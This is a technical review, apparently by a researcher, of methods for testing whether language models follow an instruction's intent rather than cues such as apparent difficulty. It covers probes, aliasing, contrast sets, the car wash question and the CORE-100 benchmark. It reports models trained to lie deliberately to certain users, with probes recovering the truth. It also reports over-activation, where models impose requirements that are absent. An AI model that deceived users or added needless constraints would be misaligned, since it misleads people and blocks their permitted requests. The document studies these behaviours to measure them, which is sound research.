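They scored it by AUC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and compared it with two other probes. One had trained on Bob's wrong labels and recovered the truth with an AUC of 0.53, which served as the floor. The other had trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts and reached 0.87 on her hard items, which served as the ceiling. The best of seven probing methods scored 0.79. The share of the gap it recovered was

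(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) = 0.26 / 0.34 ≈ 76%

or 75% with the unrounded scores. When the training and test items covered all levels of difficulty, the figure was 89%.

Results varied widely around the average. The method recovered 92% of the gap on product reviews and 86% on inference, but only 49% on subtraction and 40% on science questions. On two datasets the floor and the ceiling were so close that the percentage means little. Results also depended on the layer. The output of probes on middle layers tended to match the truth, while the output of probes on later layers sometimes matched whatever the model was about to answer. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer that did nearly as well as the best one on the type of item used for training.

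This is encouraging for supervisors who can check only easy items. Clymer and colleagues' reward models also transferred fairly well from easy to hard items, but they had no wrong rule to overcome. Mallen and colleagues' probes often recovered the right answer even when the model had learned to give a different one.

However, the trigger for the wrong rule was a name. The models learned to answer correctly for Alice and incorrectly for Bob on both easy and hard items, so difficulty didn't predict which rule applied. The experiment therefore doesn't test a rule such as "be wrong when the item is hard".

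To test that, researchers could remove the names and fine-tune a model on correct labels for easy items and Bob's labels for hard ones. This would be harder for the probe. In the original experiment, the model learned to answer some hard items correctly because Alice's prompts included them. In the new version, it would never be trained to answer a hard item correctly. Researchers also couldn't use the easy items to tell whether a probe had found the truth or the answer the model was about to give, because the model would be trained to make the two match.

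### When two targets have the same labels

Mallen and colleagues noticed a version of this problem in their own design. In Alice's prompts, the model gives the correct answer, so a probe trained on them could be tracking either the correct answer or the model's answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this perfect aliasing, meaning two possible targets have identical labels throughout the training data.

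Jayabahu studied it with a simple game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit (0 or 1), and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

| User | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In the ally rows, the two columns of labels match exactly. Training a probe to find the secret bit is therefore the same calculation as training it to find the required answer, and it produces the same weights. In the rival rows, the columns are opposites. A probe trained on allies and tested on rivals must satisfy

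AUC for the secret bit + AUC for the required answer = 1

This holds whatever the model is doing, because it follows from the labels alone.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. On rival trials, a last-layer probe trained on ally trials had an AUC of 0.994 for the required answer but 0.006 for the secret bit. A new probe trained on both ally and rival trials recovered the secret bit perfectly, so treating the first probe as a truth detector could lead someone to conclude wrongly that the model had learned to hide the truth.

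More testing on ally trials would not have exposed the ambiguity. In another experiment, Jayabahu trained two probes on Llama-3.1-8B using different system prompts. For one of those prompts, both probes were 100% accurate on ally trials outside their training data. But on the same rival trials, their AUCs for the secret bit were 0.080 and 0.986.

Training a combined probe on both kinds of trial removes the ambiguity but requires labelled examples of the model lying. The combined probe also had about twice as many training examples, which may explain part of its success. Because the prompt states the secret bit, the probe may only be reading a stored copy of it. When the model had to work out the bit from other facts, a combined probe still recovered it, but only from deeper layers and in models that didn't lie reliably.

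Recovering the bit also did not identify what controlled the answer. Pushing the Gemma model's activations along the combined probe's direction produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000. A stronger push changed many answers in a Qwen model, but it may only have biased that model towards saying 1.

Difficulty and divergence are confounded in the same way in the first version of the 1,000 instructions described at the start. A researcher who trained a probe on those items to test whether a model detects divergence might get a probe for difficulty instead.

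If a test contained only hard items whose two readings agree and easy items whose readings diverge, then by the same equation above, a probe with an AUC of 0.9 for difficulty would have an AUC of 0.1 for divergence.

### A strong student with a weaker supervisor

Aliasing also arises when the supervisor makes mistakes. "Do what the user wants" and "do what the supervisor would approve" have the same labels on items the supervisor understands, but the labels support only the second target on items the supervisor misunderstands. Researchers who work on weak-to-strong training study whether a capable model can still outperform its supervisor.

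The supervisor in these experiments is a weaker model, called the teacher. Researchers train it on a small set of correctly labelled items, have it label a larger set, and train a stronger model, called the student, only on the teacher's labels. The student can still outperform the teacher, perhaps because its earlier training gave it a better way to represent the task, so it learns the teacher's general pattern without copying all of its errors.

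*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) examines what happens when the data contains a misleading cue. In one of the datasets, the background of a photo usually indicates the type of bird, but in 5% of the original training set it points to the wrong type. The researchers varied the share of these exceptions separately in the teacher's data and the student's.

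They first analysed a simplified regression problem mathematically. When the teacher and student represent the cue in unrelated ways, the errors caused by the cue are proportional to:

- for the teacher, (share of exceptions in the test − share in the teacher's data)²
- for the student, (share in the student's data − share in the teacher's data)²

Suppose exceptions make up half of the test set. If they make up 10% of both training sets, the teacher's term is 0.4² = 0.16 and the student's is 0, so the student avoids the cue errors. If they make up 40% of the teacher's data but 10% of the student's, the teacher's term is 0.1² = 0.01 and the student's is 0.3² = 0.09. The student may then do worse than its teacher, even with unlimited data.

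If the student represents the cue exactly as the teacher does, its term equals the teacher's regardless of its training data, so it inherits the cue in full. A student is therefore most likely to avoid inheriting the cue when it represents the cue differently and its data contains about the same share of exceptions as the teacher's.

Experiments with image classifiers on four datasets fitted this pattern. When the teacher had trained on balanced data, the student improved as its own data became more balanced. When the teacher had trained on biased data, a student with equally biased data still beat it, but the advantage shrank as the student's data became more balanced. This is surprising because balancing is the usual remedy for a misleading cue. It probably happened because the teacher labeled the additional exceptions, and its labels were often wrong for those images.

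The same could happen with instructions. A developer might add medical tables that are safe to round and simple requests that shouldn't be taken literally, then ask the usual supervisors to label them. If the supervisors label by habit, for example by forbidding rounding in anything medical, the new items will reinforce the habit they were meant to break.

There are two reasons to apply these results cautiously. The experiments used image models and trained only their final layer. The mathematical analysis assumes that the teacher could learn the right rule from enough data, but a supervisor who doesn't know what a hazard ratio is will keep making the same mistake however many tables they see.

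### Retraining on confident items

Liu, Dong and Lei also tested a way to help the student. After the normal training, they selected the items on which the student was most confident and trained it again on those. For this second stage they used a loss function that punishes the student less for rejecting a label:

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. When p is 0.01, the standard loss is 4.6, but this loss with q = 0.7 is only about 1.4. Training therefore pushes the student less strongly to copy a label to which it gives a low probability.

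Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The average relative improvement ranged from 4.3% to 11.7% across the four datasets. On the bird photos, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose by 21.1% in relative terms. With a biased teacher, selecting confident items added about 3 to 5 percentage points, while changing the loss function added 1 point or less.

When the teacher was biased and the student data was balanced, part of the benefit came from discarding exceptions. The student was less confident about exceptions, so they made up a smaller share of the selected items, closer to their share in the teacher's data. Discarding them can raise accuracy when their labels are unreliable, but an instruction dataset needs them to separate intent from difficulty.

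### Crossing difficulty with divergence

Crossing difficulty with divergence makes difficulty useless as a cue, because hard items are then no more likely to diverge than easy ones. On a test with 100 items in each of the four combinations, a model that departs from the wording whenever an item is hard behaves as follows.

| | Readings agree | Readings diverge |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Follows the wording (100 right) | Follows the wording (100 wrong) |
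| Hard | Departs from the wording (100 wrong) | Departs from the wording (100 right) |

A model that departs from the wording on half of the diverging items and half of the agreeing ones scores 50% and has zero selectivity. It can score this low even if it estimates every item's difficulty perfectly. A model that follows the intent scores 100%.

A crossed design breaks the link between divergence and the builders' measure of difficulty, but visible markers still need checking because diverging items may be longer or more technical than agreeing items with the same rating. Ratings are also approximate, so if "hard" covers a wide range, the hard diverging items could be systematically harder than the hard agreeing ones.

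To help check for this, the builders could train a difficulty probe on unrelated problems, run it on the model they plan to test, and see whether its estimates predict which items diverge, testing the easy and hard groups separately. An AUC well away from 0.5 in either group would mean that difficulty still helps predict the answers. An AUC near 0.5 would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, since the probe might not work on instructions.

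Training data also needs correct labels for each combination, including the hard items whose readings agree. An ordinary supervisor can't reliably tell those from the hard items whose readings diverge, so specialists would have to label both.

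## The car wash question and pairs that differ by one fact

Balancing a dataset for difficulty relies on approximate ratings. A minimal pair controls for more, because its two versions share nearly all their words. The versions are usually about equally hard too, so a rule such as "depart from the wording when the item looks hard" produces the same response to both and gets one wrong. The domino question shows, however, that a small edit can make a problem much harder.

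### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that people who build a test should also edit some of its items by hand, making small changes that usually reverse the right answer. An item and its edited versions form a contrast set. In one example, a model has to judge from two photos whether a sentence about two chow dogs of similar colour is true. Changing "two" to "three", or "chow dogs" to "cats", makes the sentence false.

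The researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. They also measured consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every version right. The table shows four of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews, positive or negative) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| NLVR2 (sentences about pairs of photos) | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
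| DROP (reading comprehension with numbers) | 79.9% | 54.2% | 39.0% |
| Parsing (which word a phrase belongs to) | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

The edited items might have been harder, so the researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points. The largest drop was on a reading test where the model had lost 15.1 points, so extra difficulty may explain some of the models' losses but probably not most of them.

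Consistency is lower than accuracy for any model that makes mistakes, so it needs a comparison. In the parsing sets, each original sentence had one edited version. If the parser's mistakes on the two had been unrelated, it would have got both right about 0.647 × 0.460 ≈ 30% of the time. It got both right only 17.3% of the time, because it tended to attach "with" to the same word in both versions even when the correct answer changed. In "demanded talks with great urgency", the "with" phrase describes the demanding, while in "demanded talks with local US commanders" it describes the talks. A model that applies a cue rule to instructions should show the same pattern, getting one version of each pair right and the other wrong.

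Gardner and colleagues recommend that experts write the edits without consulting a model, because otherwise the items would reflect that model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes. The method can show that a model goes wrong near an item, but it can't show that the model is right there, because nobody can write every possible edit.

### Training on edited pairs

Similar edits can go into training data. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of positive and negative film reviews without making unnecessary changes. Counterfactually augmented data consists of the original items and these revisions.

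A small neural network trained on 1,707 original reviews classified 79.3% of the original test reviews correctly, but 55.7% of the revised ones. After training on both kinds, it classified about 82% of the originals and 92% of the revised reviews correctly. Some of the improvement came from making surface cues less predictive. In the original reviews, "horror" predicted a negative label and "romantic" a positive one. The workers who revised the reviews had no reason to change those words, so in the combined data each appeared about equally often with both labels. BERT, which was pretrained on far more text, depended less on such cues. When trained only on the original reviews, it classified 87.4% of the original test reviews and 82.2% of the revised ones correctly.

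The workers also revised SNLI's sentence pairs, whose labels many classifiers can guess from the hypothesis alone. On the original test, a hypothesis-only classifier scored 60.2% after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs and 44.0% after training on the same number of pairs from the augmented data. This is a large drop, given that always choosing the most common label scores 34.7%. Kaushik and colleagues report a drop from 69% to 44%, which exaggerates the effect because the 69% came from training on 500,000 pairs.

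Editing leaves traces, and BERT could use them to tell original reviews from revised ones 77.3% of the time. The traces didn't reveal the label, because workers had edited reviews with each label into the other. They would reveal it if the writers of an instruction dataset always started with an item whose literal and intended readings agree and edited it to make them differ.

### When the edits are too much alike

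A model trained on edited pairs may learn only the features that people happened to edit. Joshi and He (2021) illustrate this in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* with a premise about two children eating pizza. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis turns an entailment into a contradiction. A simple word-based model trained on this pair gives weight only to the verbs, since every other word appears once with each label. It will miss a contradiction made by changing "two" to "three".

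The same thing happened in real data. A model trained only on edits that insert words scored 79.3% on other insertions but 55.0% on edits involving negation, where a model trained on the same amount of ordinary SNLI data scored 69.3%. In a simplified mathematical version of the problem, training on incomplete edits is worse than not editing at all if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the legitimate signal.

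The edited data helped models on MultiNLI, which covers different kinds of text, only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. It didn't help RoBERTa, which scored 70.0% after training on edited pairs and 73.8% after training on ordinary ones. The edits also strengthened SNLI's existing link between negation and contradiction.

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reached the conclusion in its title, but still recommended such pairs for testing. More varied edits may fix part of the problem. Joshi and He held the number of examples fixed and got better results on MultiNLI as they included more types of edit. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to make larger and looser edits to film reviews. In some settings, these worked better for training than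 minimal edits made by people.

For the rounding instruction, the equivalent mistake would be to change only the table's heading in every pair. A model could learn to read headings and still round a column of hazard ratios under a heading it had never seen.

### Should I walk or drive?

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four leading chatbots that they wanted to wash their car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The question spread widely. In a later evaluation of 53 models, 42 answered "walk" when asked once, and only five answered "drive" in ten out of ten trials.

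The car wash question is close to a diverging item. Read literally, it is about the best way to travel 50 metres, but the person wants a clean car. The correct answer, "drive", is also ambiguous evidence. A model may give it because it has inferred that the car has to be there, or because it favours the more cautious-sounding option in any question of this kind. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) aimed to separate these explanations in *The Model Says Walk*.

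### The distance sweep

The first test varied the distance to the destination. A model that takes into account that the car must be at the car wash should answer "drive" at both 10 metres and 100 kilometres. For a trip to a coffee shop, the answer should depend on the distance.

To measure how strongly a model leaned each way, the researchers made it answer immediately and compared the probabilities of the two words:

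s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favours walking. A score of 2.2 means "walk" is about nine times as likely as "drive", because e^2.2 ≈ 9. The scores cover seven open models, 14 distances and three errands that require the car (a car wash, a petrol station and a tyre shop). Each errand is compared with the coffee shop.

The scores fell with distance in much the same way as they did for coffee, but from a lower starting point. The two curves had a correlation of at least 0.80 in all 21 combinations of model and errand. If the requirement had determined the answer, the scores would have been negative and the same at every distance. The table shows three models on the car wash.

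| Model | Car wash score at 10 m | Coffee shop score at 10 m | Drives to the car wash from | Drives to the coffee shop from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | +26.7 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.4 | +6.1 | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | 10 m | 500 m |

So the models weren't ignoring the errand. It pushed them towards driving, but by a limited amount, and a short enough distance could outweigh it. Roughly,

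s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee shop) − shift

This also explains how a model can be right without treating the requirement as decisive. GPT-OSS-120B output "drive" for all six phrasings of the car wash question, but its curve still followed its coffee shop curve, with a correlation of 0.92. Its bias towards walking short distances was slight, so the shift was enough to cancel it. At the tyre shop, where the shift was smaller, it got two of the six phrasings wrong.

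The curves are not exactly parallel. Qwen3-4B's are 13.9 apart at 10 metres but 10.1 apart on average, so the requirement flattened its curve somewhat as well as lowering it. A correlation can't show this, because a curve a tenth as steep as the coffee shop's could still have a correlation of 1 with it. The models had no chance to reason before answering, and might do better if they had.

A similar sweep varied how far someone would have to carry a large purchase. Four of six models chose the sensible option at every distance. Their curves still sloped, but the shift was large enough that the slope never changed their choice.

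In an earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues also reported that the distance mattered 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal. They got those ratios by replacing the distance with "100km away from my home" and the goal with "buy a coffee", which are not changes of equal strength. When they used vaguer replacements for both, the ratio ranged from 0.5 to 18.7. In the current version, they treat these ratios only as a rough ranking.

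### Rewrites that changed too much

The researchers' first benchmark, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), has 500 prompts. Its scenarios combine a cue that makes one option tempting, such as a short distance or a low price, with an unstated requirement that rules that option out. Most scenarios also have a rewritten version without the requirement, where the tempting option is correct.

Twelve of 14 models did worse on the rewrites, by up to 38.5 percentage points when an item counted as correct only if all ten attempts were right. The first version of the paper took this as a sign of conservative bias, meaning that models chose the option that took more work whether or not it was necessary.

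But the rewrites weren't close enough to the originals to show this. In the opening example, someone needs a car washed before a road trip. In the rewrite, they need to pick up a gift card from the car wash for a friend's birthday. The errand, the reason and the object all differ, and any of these changes could affect the answer. When Li and colleagues later audited 100 of HOB's pairs, only four met their standard for a minimal pair. The two versions in a pair differed in length by 10.2 words on average.

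Poor matching had affected another of their conclusions. At first, stronger cues didn't seem to make the questions harder. But the strong, medium and weak cues had come from different mixes of scenarios. On the 19 scenarios that had all three, average accuracy was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium one and 84.3% with the weak one. (The later analysis also counted individual attempts instead of requiring ten out of ten, which may account for some of the change.)

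### Building CORE-100

Their second benchmark, CORE-100, has 100 scenarios with four versions each:

- Active: the requirement applies but nobody mentions it.
- Removed: one edit makes the requirement irrelevant.
- Explicit: the Active version plus a clause stating the requirement.
- SalienceControl: the Active version plus an irrelevant clause.

The Active and Removed versions share the same goal and two options. They can differ in length by at most two words, and at least 80% of their characters must match by the researchers' similarity measure. For example, someone might want new tyres on a car that is parked at home in one version and already at the shop in the other.

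The irrelevant clause matches the clause that states the requirement in length, grammar and position. It controls for the possibility that any extra clause might make a model read more carefully or change its answer. If the explicit clause helps and the irrelevant one doesn't, the help must come from what the explicit clause means. The order of the options is another possible cue, so the researchers assigned it pseudo-randomly. The option that respects the requirement comes second in 57 scenarios, so a model that always picked the second option would get 57% of the Active items right. It would gain nothing on the paired comparison, because it would give the same answer to both items.

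Twenty trained annotators rated the scenarios, five per version. At least four of the five had to prefer the same action, and the preferred action had to differ between the Active and Removed versions. No annotator rated two versions of a scenario in the same round. Two other annotators compared the pairs side by side and had to agree that only the intended fact had changed.

Reaching 100 scenarios took three rounds and 141 candidates. Some candidates failed because the requirement wasn't firm enough. For instance, household bleach can be used in a swimming pool, and many urgent-care clinics treat simple fractures. Another failed because the tempting option was to deploy software without testing it, which people disliked even when nothing forbade it. HOB's opening car wash scenario also failed.

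### Selectivity and over-activation

Li and colleagues asked ten models each question seven times in July 2026. They call the option that respects the requirement the constraint-heavy action. Let pA be how often a model chooses it in the Active versions, where it is right, and pR how often it does so in the Removed versions, where it is wrong. Selectivity is the difference:

S = pA − pR

A model that always chooses the constraint-heavy action has pA = 1 and pR = 1, so its accuracy on Active items is perfect but its selectivity is zero.

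The researchers also distinguish two kinds of mistake. Over-activation (OA) is applying a requirement that isn't there, so OA = pR. Under-activation (UA) is missing one that is, so UA = 1 − pA. Finally, SBA is a balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions:

SBA = ½(pA + 1 − pR) = ½(1 + S)

Subtracting this from the accuracy on Active items shows how much a test with only those items overstates a model's ability:

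pA − SBA = ½pA − ½ + ½pR = ½(pR − (1 − pA)) = ½(OA − UA)

Claude Opus 4.6 had pA = 1.00 and pR = 0.18, so its selectivity was 0.82 and its balanced accuracy 0.91. It never missed a requirement, so UA was 0 and the overstatement was ½ × 0.18 = 0.09. It would have scored perfectly on a test with only Active items, even though it applied the requirement in nearly one in five cases where the requirement was absent.

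The table gives all ten models in order of selectivity.

| Model | pA | pR | Selectivity | Rank on Active items alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 2= |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 2= |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 | 6 |
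| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 | 8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 10 |

All ten over-activated more than they under-activated, so accuracy on Active items overstated their performance by about 4 to 11 percentage points. The annotators' selectivity was 0.867, which is probably too high an estimate for people in general because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios.

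Selectivity is the share of pairs a model gets entirely right, which is the consistency score for contrast sets, minus the share it gets entirely wrong. Hardly any model got a pair entirely wrong, so the two measures are nearly equal here. Judged by its most frequent answer to each version, Claude Opus 4.6 got 81 of the 100 pairs entirely right and chose the constraint-heavy action for both versions of the other 19.

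The models missed requirements mainly where something had to be present at the destination, as in the car wash question. On those scenarios, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right. Over-activation, where a model assumes a requirement that doesn't apply, didn't depend much on the type of requirement. A model could therefore answer the car wash question correctly and still assume the same requirement in scenarios that lacked it.

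Stating the requirement explicitly helped the models that tended to miss it. Compared with adding an irrelevant clause, it raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12. The irrelevant clause alone changed no model's accuracy by more than about 2 points, so the improvement came from the content of the explicit clause.

### Prompts that looked like fixes

Several people have tried to solve the car wash problem with better prompts. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) tested a prompt that tells the model to work through the situation, the task, the action and the result. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 0% to 85%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100. When the same instructions were placed inside the long system prompt of a commercial interview-coaching product, accuracy was 0% or 30%, depending on the user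 profile. Other parts of the system prompt encouraged the model to give its conclusion first, and in one case it answered "walk" and then correctly explained why the car had to be at the car wash.

Jo also checked whether the responses mentioned this requirement. All of the responses in the first 20 trials of the short prompt on Sonnet 4.6 did, which is better evidence than the word "drive" alone. But the correct answer was "drive" in every trial, so the experiment couldn't show whether the prompt also made the model answer "drive" when it should answer "walk".

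Li and colleagues tested for that by giving four models three prompts, which asked them to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal requires, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and prompt produced a statistically reliable gain in selectivity. Breaking the goal into steps raised DeepSeek R1's score by 0.041, with a p-value of 0.0032, or 0.038 after correcting for the 12 tests, just under the usual limit of 0.05. Six of the 12 estimates were negative, none reliably. The experiment doesn't rule out modest benefits. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to list the conditions, for example, the plausible range for the effect ran from −0.040 to +0.097.

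On HOB, that same prompt raised Llama 4 Scout's overall score from 51.2% to 57.8%, but the model got worse at the items the prompt was meant to help with.

| Llama 4 Scout on HOB | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement applies | 66.9% | 57.0% |
| Requirement removed | 28.4% | 58.2% |
| All 500 prompts | 51.2% | 57.8% |

A fourth prompt, which asked models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable, did more harm. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on Active items hardly changed, but its over-activation rose by 0.31 and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. Tests on the Active items alone would have made the prompt look harmless. A prompt telling a model to "consider what the user really wants" could cause the same problem with instructions if it made the model second-guess requests it should simply carry out.

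### A judge that knew the requirement

A biased grader can create the appearance of over-activation or hide it. AI judges often receive a note about what each item tests, and reusing one note for both halves of a pair is convenient. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 responses in two ways. In one, it saw only the question, the correct answer and the response, and in all 480 cases it agreed with a simple program that read off the chosen option.

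When the grader was also given the scenario's requirement, for example that a drive-through requires a vehicle, it still correctly graded the 360 responses where the requirement applied. But it marked 95 of the 96 correct answers to Removed items as wrong, applying the requirement even though it had been given the correct answer.

In a test of instructions, a note such as "this item tests whether the model protects hazard ratios" could lead a judge to fail a model for correctly rounding a table of dummy data. Human graders who know why an item is in the test may make a similar mistake, though this experiment didn't examine them.

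### How far CORE-100 resembles an instruction test

CORE-100 tests whether models infer ordinary facts that almost anyone could check, but developers worry most about instructions whose consequences the supervisor can't check. The validation process removes such items because four out of five annotators must agree on the answer and the researchers dropped requirements that people might dispute. Building similar pairs from specialised material would require specialist annotators.

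Another difference is that the model must choose between two options. It can't ask for clarification or say "drive, unless the car is already there", which might be the most useful answer in real life. In open-ended tasks, a model could also depart from an instruction in many ways, some better than others.

All the scenarios are in English, and Claude drafted the text, though the two Claude models came only fourth and sixth on selectivity. The car wash question was famous by July 2026, so some models may have seen it or similar questions in training. This would inflate pA more than selectivity, since memorising "drive" doesn't help with a version where walking is right. Developers have since replaced the models tested.

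None of the models were trained on CORE-100, so they had little chance to learn any pattern in its edits as a cue. That would change if a developer trained a model on the pairs, and Joshi and He's warning about narrow edits would then apply.

### Consistency across close variants

Newer models still answer closely related questions unreliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November 2026 on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts are grouped into families of four similar ones. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and close variants.

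Part of that drop is arithmetic, because four independent attempts that each have a 97% chance of success all succeed only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885). The test included a seed prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so the scores don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which limits what the test can show about written instructions.

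Over-activation can also raise consistency scores if the items aren't balanced. Li and colleagues counted how many of CORE-100's 400 prompts each model got right in all seven attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 95.0%, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro with 91.8%, although DeepSeek was more selective. The requirement applies in three of the four versions of every scenario, so a model that always chose the constraint-heavy action would score 75% on this measure.

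## Building instruction items that separate difficulty from intent

CORE-100's scenarios are all easy for people to judge, so the benchmark can't show whether a model departs from an instruction more often when the material looks hard. Testing that requires minimal pairs at two levels of difficulty. The design below, which nobody has built or run, illustrates this with the instruction to round every figure in a table.

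### Four kinds of table

The items vary in whether the table looks easy or hard and in whether the literal and intended readings agree or diverge. Each of the four combinations has 100 items.

| | Readings agree | Readings diverge |
|---|---|---|
| Looks easy | Athletics results with a column of warm-up times in minutes (9.84, 9.89, 10.02) | The same results, with the same figures as 100-metre times in seconds |
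| Looks hard | Clinical trial results with a column of patients' average ages (61.4, 58.7, 63.2) | The same results with a column of hazard ratios (0.62, 0.71, 1.38) |

In each row, the writer edits only one column. Rounding the warm-up times is harmless, but rounding the race times would turn them all into 10 and make three runners appear to tie.

The trial pair is flawed because a model could solve it by leaving small numbers unrounded, without knowing what a hazard ratio is. The athletics pair avoids this because only the heading changes. To keep models from relying on headings alone, other pairs should change a unit, a footnote or the stated purpose of the table.

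The easy and hard tables should have the same number of rows, columns and decimal places, and should appear with the same wordings of the instruction. Otherwise, comparing them would mix the effect of difficulty with that of length or phrasing. One way to match them is to build the items in sets of four, with an athletics pair and a trial pair of the same shape. All four items in a set use the same wording, such as "Could you round...?"

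Matching length will not stop the wording from revealing which tables are hard. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how hard students found about 4,000 AMC maths problems. Length alone had a rank correlation of 0.15 with difficulty, while a simple model based on the words reached 0.72 to 0.74. In the rounding test, it is fine for medical words to signal difficulty as long as they don't signal whether the literal and intended readings differ. Each subject area must therefore have equal numbers of items where the two readings agree and items where they differ.

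### What each rule scores

The 400 items form 200 pairs. A model gets a pair right if it rounds the edited column in the agreeing version and leaves it unrounded in the diverging one. A program can check this by looking for decimals. The last column shows the score on a test with only the easy agreeing and hard diverging items.

| Rule | Easy, agree | Easy, diverge | Hard, agree | Hard, diverge | Average | Pairs right | Two cells only |
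|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always literal | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Always depart | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Depart when it looks hard | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| Follow intent | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 200 | 100% |

A model that departed from the wording at random half the time would also average 50%, but it would get about 50 of the 200 pairs right. An average of 50% with no pairs right therefore points to a fixed rule rather than guessing.

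### Two contrasts

Real models will fall between these rules. Two differences help describe them, where d is the share of items in a cell on which the model departs from the wording:

effect of divergence = d(diverging) − d(agreeing), at one level of difficulty

effect of apparent difficulty = d(hard, agreeing) − d(easy, agreeing)

The effect of divergence is selectivity, calculated separately for easy and hard items. A model that follows intent scores 1 on the effect of divergence and 0 on the effect of apparent difficulty, while the cue rule scores 0 on divergence and 1 on apparent difficulty.

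Suppose a model departs from the literal reading on 5% of easy items where the literal and intended readings agree, and on 80% of easy items where they diverge. On hard items, the rates are 35% and 85%. Divergence then raises the departure rate by 75 percentage points on easy items and 50 on hard ones, and apparent difficulty raises it by 30 points when the readings agree. The model's average accuracy over the four cells is 81%, but it would be 90% on a test with only the easy agreeing and hard diverging items. With 100 items per cell, the 95% interval for the 30-point effect is about 20 to 40 points, so a test this size would miss a small effect.

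An effect of 0.30 doesn't prove that the model uses a cue rule, because the model may not know that the ages are safe to round. Researchers could check this by asking it in a separate conversation whether rounding that column would do any damage. If it correctly answers no but still leaves the ages unrounded, a lack of knowledge doesn't explain its behavior.

They also need to decide in advance how to count responses in which the model asks what the user wants, or rounds the hazard ratios and adds a warning. Reporting these separately would be better than forcing them into either category.

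### Auditing a draft

The audit starts by hiding the edited column and training a classifier to predict from everything else whether the readings diverge. If the writers changed nothing else, the two halves of each pair are identical, and the classifier can't beat 50%. But a writer who swaps ages for hazard ratios may also retitle the table or add a few words to the instruction, and a score above 50% would reveal this.

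Builders must keep both halves of a pair together when they split the data into training and test sets. Otherwise, the classifier will train on one half and wrongly give the other half the same label. This could pull the score below 50% and hide a real leak.

Hiding the column also hides any cue inside it, so another classifier should use only the column's surface features, such as the size of its numbers and the length of its heading. This classifier would detect the small numbers in the trial pair. On 400 items, chance can move its score about 5 points either side of 50%.

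The builders then rewrite or remove the items that leak and retrain both classifiers from scratch, since the changes may have created new cues. When removing items, they should remove both items in a pair, because leaving one behind, as AFLite often did, creates a new cue.

Finally, the builders should run the audit on subjects and writers that they set aside before it began. A low score on the filtered items is weak evidence, because the builders kept changing those items until the score was low.

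### Which cells can go into training

A test can show which rule a model prefers only if the training data fit both rules. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used a design much like the four cells to study grammar. In one of its 20 tasks, every training sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences labelled 0 had neither feature. The test sentences had one feature without the other and came from new templates, so a model couldn't succeed by recognising a template.

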